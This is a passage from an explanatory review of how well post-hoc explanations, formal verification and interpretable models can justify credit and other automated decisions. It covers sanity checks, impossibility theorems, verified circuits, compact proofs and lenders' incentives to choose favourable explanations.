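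*Do not explain without context* (2021) treats a different reference distribution as answering a different question, and the advice in its title is reasonable here. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) describes the usual choice of background data as "arbitrary". A lender could remove much of the ambiguity by stating the comparison in the notice, for example, "compared with the average approved applicant, your income lowered your score most". An assessor could then verify the sentence exactly. Regulation B does not require lenders to state the comparison, and a lender with only two factors could list both. The choice of comparison matters more when a model has twenty factors and the notice has room for four.

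### Randomising the model

Some tests check only whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned, so they need no reference applicant. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two such tests for saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered most.

One test compared a trained network's maps before and after its weights were replaced with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should look very different. The other test compared the maps of two networks, one trained on correctly labelled images and the other trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The networks tested included Inception v3, a large image classifier of the time, and smaller ones trained on handwritten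 digits and pictures of clothing.

Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised the whole network, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. Someone judging the maps by eye could have mistaken those from a randomised network for genuine explanations.

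*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the sanity checks depend on the data. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original tests, passed modified tests that used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The original failure may therefore be due to the images as well as the method.

Researchers still use the check, sometimes to support more than it can establish. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps from before and after, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a map that highlighted pixels by a meaningless formula based on the weights would also change when the weights did. An assessor could reasonably reject a method for failing the check on data like the provider's,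 but passing is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Disagreement between methods

Running several methods may not give an assessor more confidence in an explanation, because the methods often disagree. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

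Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

|top k of e₁ ∩ top k of e₂| / k

Stricter measures also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The researchers applied six methods to predictions about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs, using models that ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. For the top eleven words in news articles, agreement on both word and rank was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has twenty features, than on the defendant data, which has seven.

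Agreement between methods also depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs when the features were large patches of the image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when the features were individual pixels.

On the data about defendants, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each gradient by the input value, but methods from different pairs disagreed. This is probably because the two pairs measure different things, as the simple credit score illustrates. For every applicant, one extra unit of income adds 3 points and one extra unit of history adds 2, so the gradients are 3 and 2. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives this applicant 3 for income and 0 for history,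 because her history of 0 contributes no points. Both sets of numbers are correct, so the disagreement does not show that either method is unfaithful.

Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to a further group of researchers and practitioners. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. They favoured SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, but its popularity is not evidence that it was right. A lender free to choose after seeing the results could pick whichever explanation suited it.

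*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree. This could reduce confusion for a company, but it makes agreement less useful to an assessor, because two methods do not independently support each other if the model was trained to make them agree.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a user can infer from an attribution what the model would do if one feature changed slightly. Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, and many people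 consider them more reliable for that reason.

Suppose two models score applicants on income alone, and both give 4 points at income 1 and 6 points at income 3. Model A's score rises steadily between these incomes, whereas model B's falls to 2 points at income 2 and then climbs to 6. If an applicant has income 1 and the reference applicant has income 3, completeness requires the attribution to be 4 − 6 = −2 for both models. A small rise in income would help the applicant under model A and harm her under model B, but she can't tell from the attribution which model scored her.

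The general theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that a small change makes sense within some interval around the applicant's value, and that the reference data include some values outside that interval. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions that behave in any given way near the applicant and then bend elsewhere, as model B does. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not.

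Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule a user might apply to the attribution:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the rate at which the user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the rate at which she correctly concludes that the model lacks it. Both are worst-case rates over all the models in the set. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the same limit.

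A worst case might be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and measured each network's actual behavior by shifting one feature at a time and rerunning it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data but were no better than guessing on images. The networks were small by 2026 standards, but the theorem does not depend on their size as long as the set of models is rich enough.

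This result is hard to reconcile with the highest score that Sovrano and colleagues give exact SHAP values for leaving out only irrelevant features. If model B gave 4 points instead of 6 at income 3, income would have a SHAP value of zero, even though the score would still fall when income rose from 1 to 2. SHAP is still suitable for dividing a score gap between features, as some lenders do for refusal notices, but not for telling applicants what to change.

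Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to know how a model responds to a change should make the change and rerun the model. If L limits how steeply the model's output can change, n random trials within a distance δ detect a response of size ε with a sensitivity of at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Reruns of the model never show a response that is absent. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs achieve a sensitivity above 90%. This is feasible for a typical credit model, although the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. A company that follows the Court of Justice's suggestion about variations in a customer's data should therefore rerun its model rather than infer the answer from SHAP values.

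*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends the earlier negative results by showing that attributions to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions when the features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which supports treating balance, limit and utilisation as one reason.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation reveals beyond the decision itself. They start with all the models that would give an applicant the same output, then keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex, using a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise. By this standard, counterfactual explanations and gradients are uninformative if the model could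 be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. They become informative under stronger assumptions, such as a limit on how steep the function or how deep the tree can be.

The paper concludes that without such assurances, current explanations of single decisions are "meaningless", and its authors find it hard to imagine that they would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. "Meaningless" seems too strong. If a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it would have approved her with an income of £45,000, she has learned something about her own case, even if the statement hardly narrows down the possible models and doesn't tell her what would happen at £46,000. The paper proposes that the developer either disclose that the model is simple or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant's data, as the explanation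 cards described earlier do.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid these difficulties by using models that people can understand directly. She reasons that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the person affected may not know whether the explanation she received is wrong.

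An explanation can closely match a model's outputs without being faithful to the model. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race could reproduce many of COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS does not use race. She argues that the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

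Rudin also disputes the belief that readable models must be less accurate. According to her, a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires over 130 factors. With that many entries per form, a 1% error rate would mean that more than half of the forms contain a mistake. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions.

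She has proposed that nobody use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that such a rule would make opaque models very rare in these decisions. Taken literally, the rule may be too strict, because it is extremely hard to prove that no such interpretable model exists. A regulator could more realistically require companies to document a serious attempt to build one.

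The case for readable models is strong in lending, where the data usually consist of meaningful fields such as income and late payments, and where scorecards are already easy to check. But a complex model may capture a real pattern that a simple one misses. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the age of a credit file could count for or against an applicant depending on how much credit she was using. The traditional scorecard measure often missed this effect, while their estimates based on a more complex model recovered it. They built the effect into the simulation, so the result shows that such patterns can matter but not how common they are in real lending.

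Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrow statement about one applicant, such as a counterfactual, can be exactly true of a model that nobody can read. Even with a readable model, the lender must choose a reference for comparison. The score 3 × income + 2 × history is easy to read, but the main reason for the refusal still depends on whether the lender compares the applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones.

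Her evidence on accuracy comes mainly from structured data. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but argues that designers can make image models partly interpretable without losing accuracy. She also allows that some high-stakes uses might require a completely opaque model, although she had not encountered such a use by 2018. Large language models are now the most prominent possible example, because nobody has built an interpretable model that can do the same range of work.

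## What a formal proof of an explanation requires

Deletion tests and randomisation checks test an explanation on a limited number of cases, so an explanation can pass them and still fail on an untested record. A formal proof covers every record in a stated domain. Researchers can now prove some statements about which inputs determine a network's output and which internal parts reproduce it. Someone must still choose the domain, the tolerance and the statement to prove, and what an assessor learns from the proof depends largely on these choices.

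Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her at any income of £45,000 or more. To prove this, the bank needs:

1. A fixed model. The proof applies to one set of weights and lapses when the bank retrains the model. Showing that the bank really uses this version takes other tools, such as cryptographic proofs.
2. An explanation with a mathematical meaning. "Income mattered most" has none until somebody defines "mattered". "Approved at every income from £45,000 upwards" does have one.
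3. A relation between the explanation and the model, with a tolerance. Here the relation is exact, since the model must approve. If the explanation is a simplified copy of the model, the bank must state how far the two scores may differ.
4. An input domain, such as incomes from £45,000 to £200,000 with the applicant's other data unchanged.
5. A sound checker, meaning a program that never certifies a false statement. It may fail to certify some true ones. Computers also round numbers, so a proof about exact arithmetic needs a further argument about rounding.
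6. An argument that the proved property is the one the law or safety requirement calls for.

Software can help with most of this list but not with the last item, which is a matter of validation.

### Sufficient reasons for a refusal

The best-developed proofs concern abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that fixes the model's output, whatever values the other features take. In the notation used earlier, a set S of features is sufficient for the decision f(x) over a domain D if:

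for every x′ in D, if x′ agrees with x on S, then f(x′) = f(x)

The set of all features always satisfies this definition, so researchers look for small sets. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features.

A lender approves applicants who have either a guarantor or both a job and a clean credit history. It refuses an applicant who has a job, a bad history and no guarantor. Her bad history and missing guarantor are together sufficient for the refusal, because the lender would refuse her with or without a job. Neither is sufficient alone, because she would have been approved with either a guarantor or a clean history. The minimal explanation is therefore "bad history and no guarantor".

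Now suppose that nobody in the domain with a bad history has a guarantor, perhaps because guarantors turn such people down. Every applicant with a bad history then fails the rule, so the bad history alone is sufficient for rejection. The rule and the applicant are the same as before, and both proofs are correct. But the shorter explanation depends on a claim about the world, which the lender must support with evidence. If an applicant with a bad history finds a guarantor, the lender will approve him, and the shorter explanation will rest on a false assumption. It also omits the fact that a guarantor would have got the first applicant her loan.

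A second applicant has no job, a bad history and no guarantor. His refusal has two minimal explanations, "no job and no guarantor" and "bad history and no guarantor". A simple search program finds one of them by going through the features in order and dropping each one that the remaining features make unnecessary. The explanation he receives therefore depends on the order of the features. If the program starts with the job, it drops the job and reports the history and the guarantor, but if it starts with the history, it reports the job and the guarantor. Neither explanation tells him that finding a job or cleaning up his history would not be enough by itself. A sufficient reason for a refusal is different from advice on how to reverse it, so a lender required to give both must prove that each is correct.

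### How software checks a neural network

Anyone can check a three-part rule by hand, but checking a neural network requires a verifier. This program takes the network and descriptions of the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs. It either proves that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output or finds a counterexample. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, a researcher fixes those features, lets the rest vary within the domain, and forbids every decision except the original one.

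Most of the networks in this research use ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which units are on, meaning that they pass their input through, the network is a linear function and easy to check. But 20 units can have about a million on-off patterns, and 100 units about 10³⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these patterns by calculating a range guaranteed to contain the output. If the whole range is safe, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits the problem in two, with one unit on in the first half and off in the second, and tries again on each half.

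The ranges a verifier computes can be much too wide. Suppose a network calculates h − h, where h lies between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but a verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets a range from −1 to 1. This range is valid because it contains the true output, but it may be too wide to prove a true claim about the network.

VeriX, a method from 2023, uses a verifier to test one feature at a time, like the search program in the lending example. VeriX+ saves time by testing features in batches. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2025) reports timings for both strategies on a network with 20 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits. Testing one feature at a time took 183 seconds per image on average, and testing in batches took 65. De Palma and Urban's own algorithm, FaVeX, was up to 13 times faster than the earlier ones on networks of this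 size.

In these experiments, "whatever values the other features take" covers only a small region around one image, because each free pixel may change by at most a set amount r. If r is tiny, no change within the region alters the decision, so the empty set counts as a sufficient explanation. If r is large, a sufficient explanation may need nearly every pixel. An assessor who receives a verified explanation without the value of r can't tell how much it guarantees.

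With larger networks, the verifier can also run out of time. De Palma and Urban tested a network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, allowing 60 seconds for each query. On three images of digits, an explanation took about four hours on average and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The verifier ran out of time on every one of those pixels, and the standard method keeps a pixel when that happens, so none of them was shown to be necessary. The guarantee still holds, because those pixels do fix the output within the region, but an explanation that includes over half the image is not very informative.

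De Palma and Urban therefore separate the pixels for which the verifier finds a counterexample from those it leaves undecided, which seems a more honest way to report the result. On the same three images, the verifier found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided, in about 74 minutes. The network came from research on training networks so that verifiers can certify them, and an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

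Boumazouza and colleagues gain speed by dropping many features at once. This requires care because two features can each be unnecessary even though at least one of them is needed. For example, an applicant with a job, a clean history and a guarantor would still pass after losing either the job or the guarantor, but not after losing both. Their method adds up the worst effects that the features in a batch could have, and drops the batch only if the total can't change the decision. They report the first explanations of this type for a ResNet, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The explanations are valid but may be larger than necessary, because the calculation relies on ranges that are too wide.

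Lenders face an easier problem than these image experiments suggest. A credit model may have twenty inputs instead of hundreds of pixels, and researchers have developed formal explanations for linear models, decision trees and tree ensembles. For a lender, describing the domain may be harder than running the verifier. If the domain leaves out the equation that links credit limit, balance and utilisation, the verifier can return a counterexample that no applicant could match, and the explanation will include features it does not need.

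### Proofs about circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verifiers to examine the network's internals. Researchers usually test a claim that a circuit is responsible for some behaviour by patching, which means replacing all activity outside the circuit with fixed values, such as zeros or averages. If the output hardly changes, the circuit passes. Researchers normally do this for a sample of inputs, and a small change to one of those inputs can make the patched network's output differ from the original network's.

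Hadad and colleagues define two guarantees that hold over whole regions. A circuit C is input-robust if, with the rest of the network patched to fixed values:

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ t for every input z within distance r of the chosen images

Here f_C is the function that the circuit computes and t is the tolerance. Patching robustness requires the circuit's output to stay within t of the network's output on the chosen images when the parts outside the circuit take any values they could take on inputs in a stated region. This responds to the complaint that replacing those parts with zeros is arbitrary, since the network may never produce zeros there in normal use.

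A verifier checks one network at a time, but these definitions compare a network with a circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than t. For patching robustness, the circuit receives a chosen image while the full network receives any input from the region, and the full network's activations replace those of the components left out of the circuit.

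The search starts from the complete network, which trivially agrees with itself, and tries to remove one part at a time. The proving version removes a part only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit. The sampling version checks only that the smaller circuit agrees with the complete network on the chosen images, three per batch. Hadad and colleagues ran both versions on at least 100 batches for each of four tasks. One of these, TaxiNet, uses runway images to steer a taxiing aircraft.

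| Task | Parts in the network | Average circuit size, sampled / proved | Robust circuits, sampled / proved | Average seconds, sampled / proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% | 0.11 / 991 |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% | 0.31 / 612 |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% | 0.01 / 180 |

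More than half of the sampled circuits for CIFAR-10, and nine in ten for TaxiNet, disagreed with the network by more than the tolerance somewhere close to the images on which they had matched it. These figures exclude the 1% to 5% of batches in which the verifier ran out of time while checking the sampled circuit. The proving version scores 100% by construction, because it never accepts an uncertified circuit. As the size and time columns show, the guarantee added about three filters on CIFAR-10 and increased the running time from a quarter of a second to about 50 minutes. Three images are a weak sample, and a version that tried a thousand altered images might have found many of the failures with much less computation than the proving version.

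The results depend heavily on r. When r was 0.005, 46% of the sampled circuits for handwritten digits were robust, but none were when r was 0.05. The theorem was stronger at the larger value, but the proved circuits explained almost nothing because they kept nearly the whole network, an average of 28.75 of the 31 neurons.

For the three classification tasks, the tolerance applied only to the raw score for the correct class. On CIFAR-10, the circuit's score for that class could differ from the network's by up to 2, and its scores for the other nine classes could differ by any amount. A certified circuit could therefore classify an image differently from the network. An assessor who needs the circuit to reach the same decisions would have to ask for a proof of that instead.

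Patching gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, 46.4% of the circuits found by patching with zeros and 33.3% of those found by patching with averages were robust over the whole patching region. The proved circuits were about the same size and took about 90 minutes each.

### Different circuits with the same output

People generally find smaller circuits easier to understand, so Hadad and colleagues also prove how small a circuit is. They illustrate four grades of minimality with a toy network of six parts, which can be read as a lending model. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the applicant speaks Finnish and x₂ is 1 if she has a recent late payment. The network combines its parts' outputs with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The part v₁ outputs x₂, v₂ and v₃ each output x₁, v₄ and v₅ each output x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network always outputs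 x₂, which indicates whether she has a recent late payment.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is indispensable | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

All four circuits match the network's output exactly on every possible input, but v₁ never uses the applicant's language, while v₂ and v₄ use it and cancel its effect. An auditor who received v₁ would conclude that the model ignores language, and an auditor who received v₂ would conclude that it processes language internally. Choosing the smallest circuit does not resolve the disagreement, because the network computes all six parts. A proof that a circuit reproduces the network's output is therefore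 good evidence about outputs, but much weaker evidence that the model complies with a rule about which information it may use to produce them.

The toy network also shows why the search can stop too early. The part v₁ works alone, but adding v₂ breaks the circuit, so removing one part at a time may not find the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that this search always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the circuit must satisfy both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and values from different inputs can be combined freely.

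*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that its method will find the same circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find it. An assessor might value this because two laboratories with slightly different data should then report the same circuit, although that circuit could still misdescribe the model.

### Compact proofs

The proofs so far concern small regions around particular inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove statements about a model's accuracy over all its inputs, using an explanation of the model to shorten the proof, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

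There are only 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million, so a computer can test a model on all of them. This proves the model's exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. The researchers therefore examined how the models work. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the number that receives the most attention.

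A shorter proof uses part of this structure. To certify the sequence 5, 12, 40, 23, it only needs to check sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 23 and 12, 12, 40, 23, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. If the model gets all of these right, the mathematics of attention guarantees that it gets the original right too. This proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and certifies an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that rely on the full explanation need about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them certifies only 70.2%.

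The proof loses accuracy because it has to assume that every part the explanation leaves out behaves as badly as possible. Gross and colleagues found that small errors in several parts could combine into a huge worst-case error, even though the real errors largely cancelled, much as the range for h − h is far too wide when each h is bounded separately. Some of their short proofs certified an accuracy of only about 0.0003%. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up in a network, which would be a serious obstacle for larger models.

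*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes grading an explanation by turning it into a program that returns a guaranteed bound on performance. Tighter bounds and proofs that need less computation count in the explanation's favour. In the experiments, models whose attention fitted the simple description better tended to get higher certified accuracy from proofs of the same length, but the relationship was only moderate, with an R² of 0.41 for the proof strategy where it was clearest.

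In a compact proof, a false explanation makes the bound worse but can't make the theorem false, so an assessor could rely on the certified number even if nobody trusted the company's explanation. The number can be accuracy or any other score with an exact definition, including one for compliance with a rule, if someone can write the rule that precisely.

### Checking each step of an interpretation

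*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out four axioms meant to catch interpretations that predict a model's answers but misdescribe how it reaches them. The paper treats an interpretation as a short program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. Two axioms require the network's internal state, translated into human terms, to match the program's state. One compares the states when the program runs from the beginning, so errors can build up, and the other compares them one step at a time. The remaining two require the network's answer to stay the same when the program replaces either the first stages of the network or any single stage.

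Palumbo and colleagues estimate from random inputs how often each axiom fails and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. In one test they found no mismatches among 80,000 formulas, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.0037%. This does not prove that the axioms hold, because a sample can never bring the bound down to zero.

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a logical formula with five variables and ten clauses can be true. According to their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second check the formula under different assignments of true and false to the variables. They wrote a simple description and a more complicated one of what these neurons respond to. The simple description mispredicted the pattern of active neurons for up to 30.9% of formulas, and the complicated one for up to 18.2%. But when the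 researchers replaced the neurons with each description, the simple one changed the network's answer in at most 0.29% of cases, and the complicated one in at most 1.28%.

An assessor who looked only at answers would choose the simple description, even though it describes what happens inside less accurately. The 30.9% figure probably overstates how misleading the simple description is, because the test of the internal state counts even one wrong neuron out of 34 as a failure.

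They also tested a well-known interpretation of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. When they treated internal states as equal if those states had the same later effects, they found no mismatches. When they instead rounded the values of one stage to one decimal place, that stage failed the tests of internal state completely. The network and the interpretation were the same in both cases, so a specification that requires internal states to match must also define "matching".

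### Limits from complexity theory

These proofs are slow partly because the underlying problem is hard. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, note that provable explanations rely on verification queries that other researchers have shown to be NP-complete. All known methods for solving such problems have running times that grow exponentially in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues save time by first checking the explanation on a smaller, simplified network and restoring detail only when the check fails.

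Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied interpretability by asking how computationally hard it is to answer questions about a model's decisions. Boumazouza and colleagues summarise research showing that finding an abductive explanation is feasible for some classifiers but computationally hard for random forests and neural networks.

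Understanding circuits can be harder still. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) analyses, among other problems, the search for the smallest part of a network that can reproduce the behaviour of the whole. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Accepting a nearly correct answer may not help, because Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, report a proof that the task of understanding circuits, as they define it, cannot be approximated efficiently either.

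One response is to accept a weaker standard, such as the quasi-minimal circuit that Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduce in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A search that halves the candidates each time can find one in about 7 checks for a network with 72 filters. Trying to remove each filter once takes 72 checks, and repeating the process until no single filter can be removed may take 2,628. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain only one part that matters and dozens that do not.

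These are worst-case results, and solvers often do much better on practical problems. The results also matter less for compliance, because no law discussed here requires the smallest explanation, and checking a proposed explanation is easier than finding the smallest one. Refuting a false claim of sufficiency is easier still, because a single counterexample is enough. A regulator could therefore reasonably expect the lender to produce the proof, while an applicant's lawyer would need only one record on which the explanation fails.

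### How large a model a proof can cover

| Result | Largest model | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive explanation, De Palma and Urban | Image network with 17.2 million parameters | Small changes to one image |
| Certified circuit, Hadad and colleagues | Image network with 72 filters | Small changes to three images |
| Compact proof, Gross and colleagues | One-layer transformer with about 8,300 parameters | All 16.8 million sequences |
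| Axioms, tested statistically, Palumbo and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | A random sample; no proof |

The proof for the largest model covers the smallest set of inputs. The proof that covers every input is for a model with a few thousand parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Large language models also take text as input, and "a small change" to a text has no obvious definition. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. That may be right for local guarantees, but better verifiers would not solve the problem of accumulating errors that Gross and colleagues found in a one-layer model.

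### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover what an AI system does in the world as well as what it computes. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A safety specification states what must hold, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the real world, or what people want from it, accurately enough for such a guarantee to mean much in practice.

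Whether a proof needs a world model depends on the requirement. Suppose a rule requires that changing only an applicant's mother tongue never change her score. An engineer can join two copies of the model, give them records that differ only in mother tongue, and use a verifier to search for a case in which the scores differ. This needs no world model because the rule concerns only the model's calculations, so the critics' objection does not apply if the verifier finishes.

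It is harder to prove compliance with a rule that the lender must approve equally creditworthy Finnish and Swedish speakers at similar rates. Whether the model complies depends on who applies, where they live and how reliably they repay. The proof therefore needs a description of that population, which the lender can only test against data. A flawless proof may still describe last year's applicants instead of current ones. One unusual applicant was enough to refute even a very small world model, the assumption that nobody with a bad history has a guarantor.

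TaxiNet is closer to what Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Hadad and colleagues certified that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for images similar to three given ones, but an airport needs the aircraft to stay where it should. Proving that would require a model of the camera, the steering, the weather and the markings on the ground. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, though they do not claim that it must be complete. They also want it to err on the side of caution where feasible, for instance by allowing for stronger winds than are likely. This works well for wind, which has a known range, but much less well for a hazard that nobody thought to include.

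*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents could learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and points to methods for learning them with measurable error. If the error stayed within its measured limits in new conditions, engineers could add it to the guarantee as a margin. However, Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can lead to unsafe decisions. On this evidence, the critics are right that a guarantee about the physical world is no stronger than the tests behind its world model. The guarantee may still be useful, because engineers can see from it exactly which assumptions to test.

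The critics' case is strongest for requirements about people. Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations", and proving that a bank had met this standard would take a mathematical model of what applicants understand, which nobody has. The bank could prove that its statement about incomes above £45,000 is true of its model throughout a stated domain, but it would have to test the wording on applicants to find out whether the statement is clear.

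## Explanations supplied by the company under examination

A lender that refuses an applicant usually computes the explanation itself, and it gains if she accepts the explanation and does not complain. It also makes most of the choices the explanation depends on, including the method, the settings, the version of the model it shows and the reference group. In the earlier example, changing the reference group alone changed the main reason from history to income. The lender can make all of these choices in its own favour without stating anything false.

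### The argument from opposing interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can get. A bank and an applicant who may sue it have opposing interests. Bordt and colleagues argue that after-the-fact explanations of single decisions fail between such opponents:

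1. The law asks for explanations so that people can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. Only a true explanation serves these purposes.
2. A company that expects a challenge gains from an explanation that is hard to challenge.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many explanations are defensible.
4. The company selects one of them, because it controls the method, the settings, the model and the reference data.
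5. An outsider can check whether the explanation is consistent with the model, but can't show that another explanation would have been more correct.

They conclude that such explanations are trivial at best, and harmful if they make an unjustified decision look objective.

Experiments support the claim that the company has many explanations to choose from. Researchers applied four methods to the same prediction by the same model, using American census data. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first feature in the data, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. On the German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person.

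The claim about incentives is weaker. Bordt and colleagues point out that people trust an expert who has been right many times, whereas an applicant typically receives one explanation and never deals with the lender again. But the lender deals with its regulator repeatedly, and a large enough fine could outweigh what it gains by misleading applicants. Fines can deter the lender only if the regulator can detect misleading explanations, so much of the argument depends on what outsiders can check.

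Some explanations, such as counterfactuals, can be exactly true even of an opaque model, but the lender can still choose which true explanation to give. If its model penalises Finnish speakers, the lender could truthfully tell one of them that he would have got the loan with a higher income.

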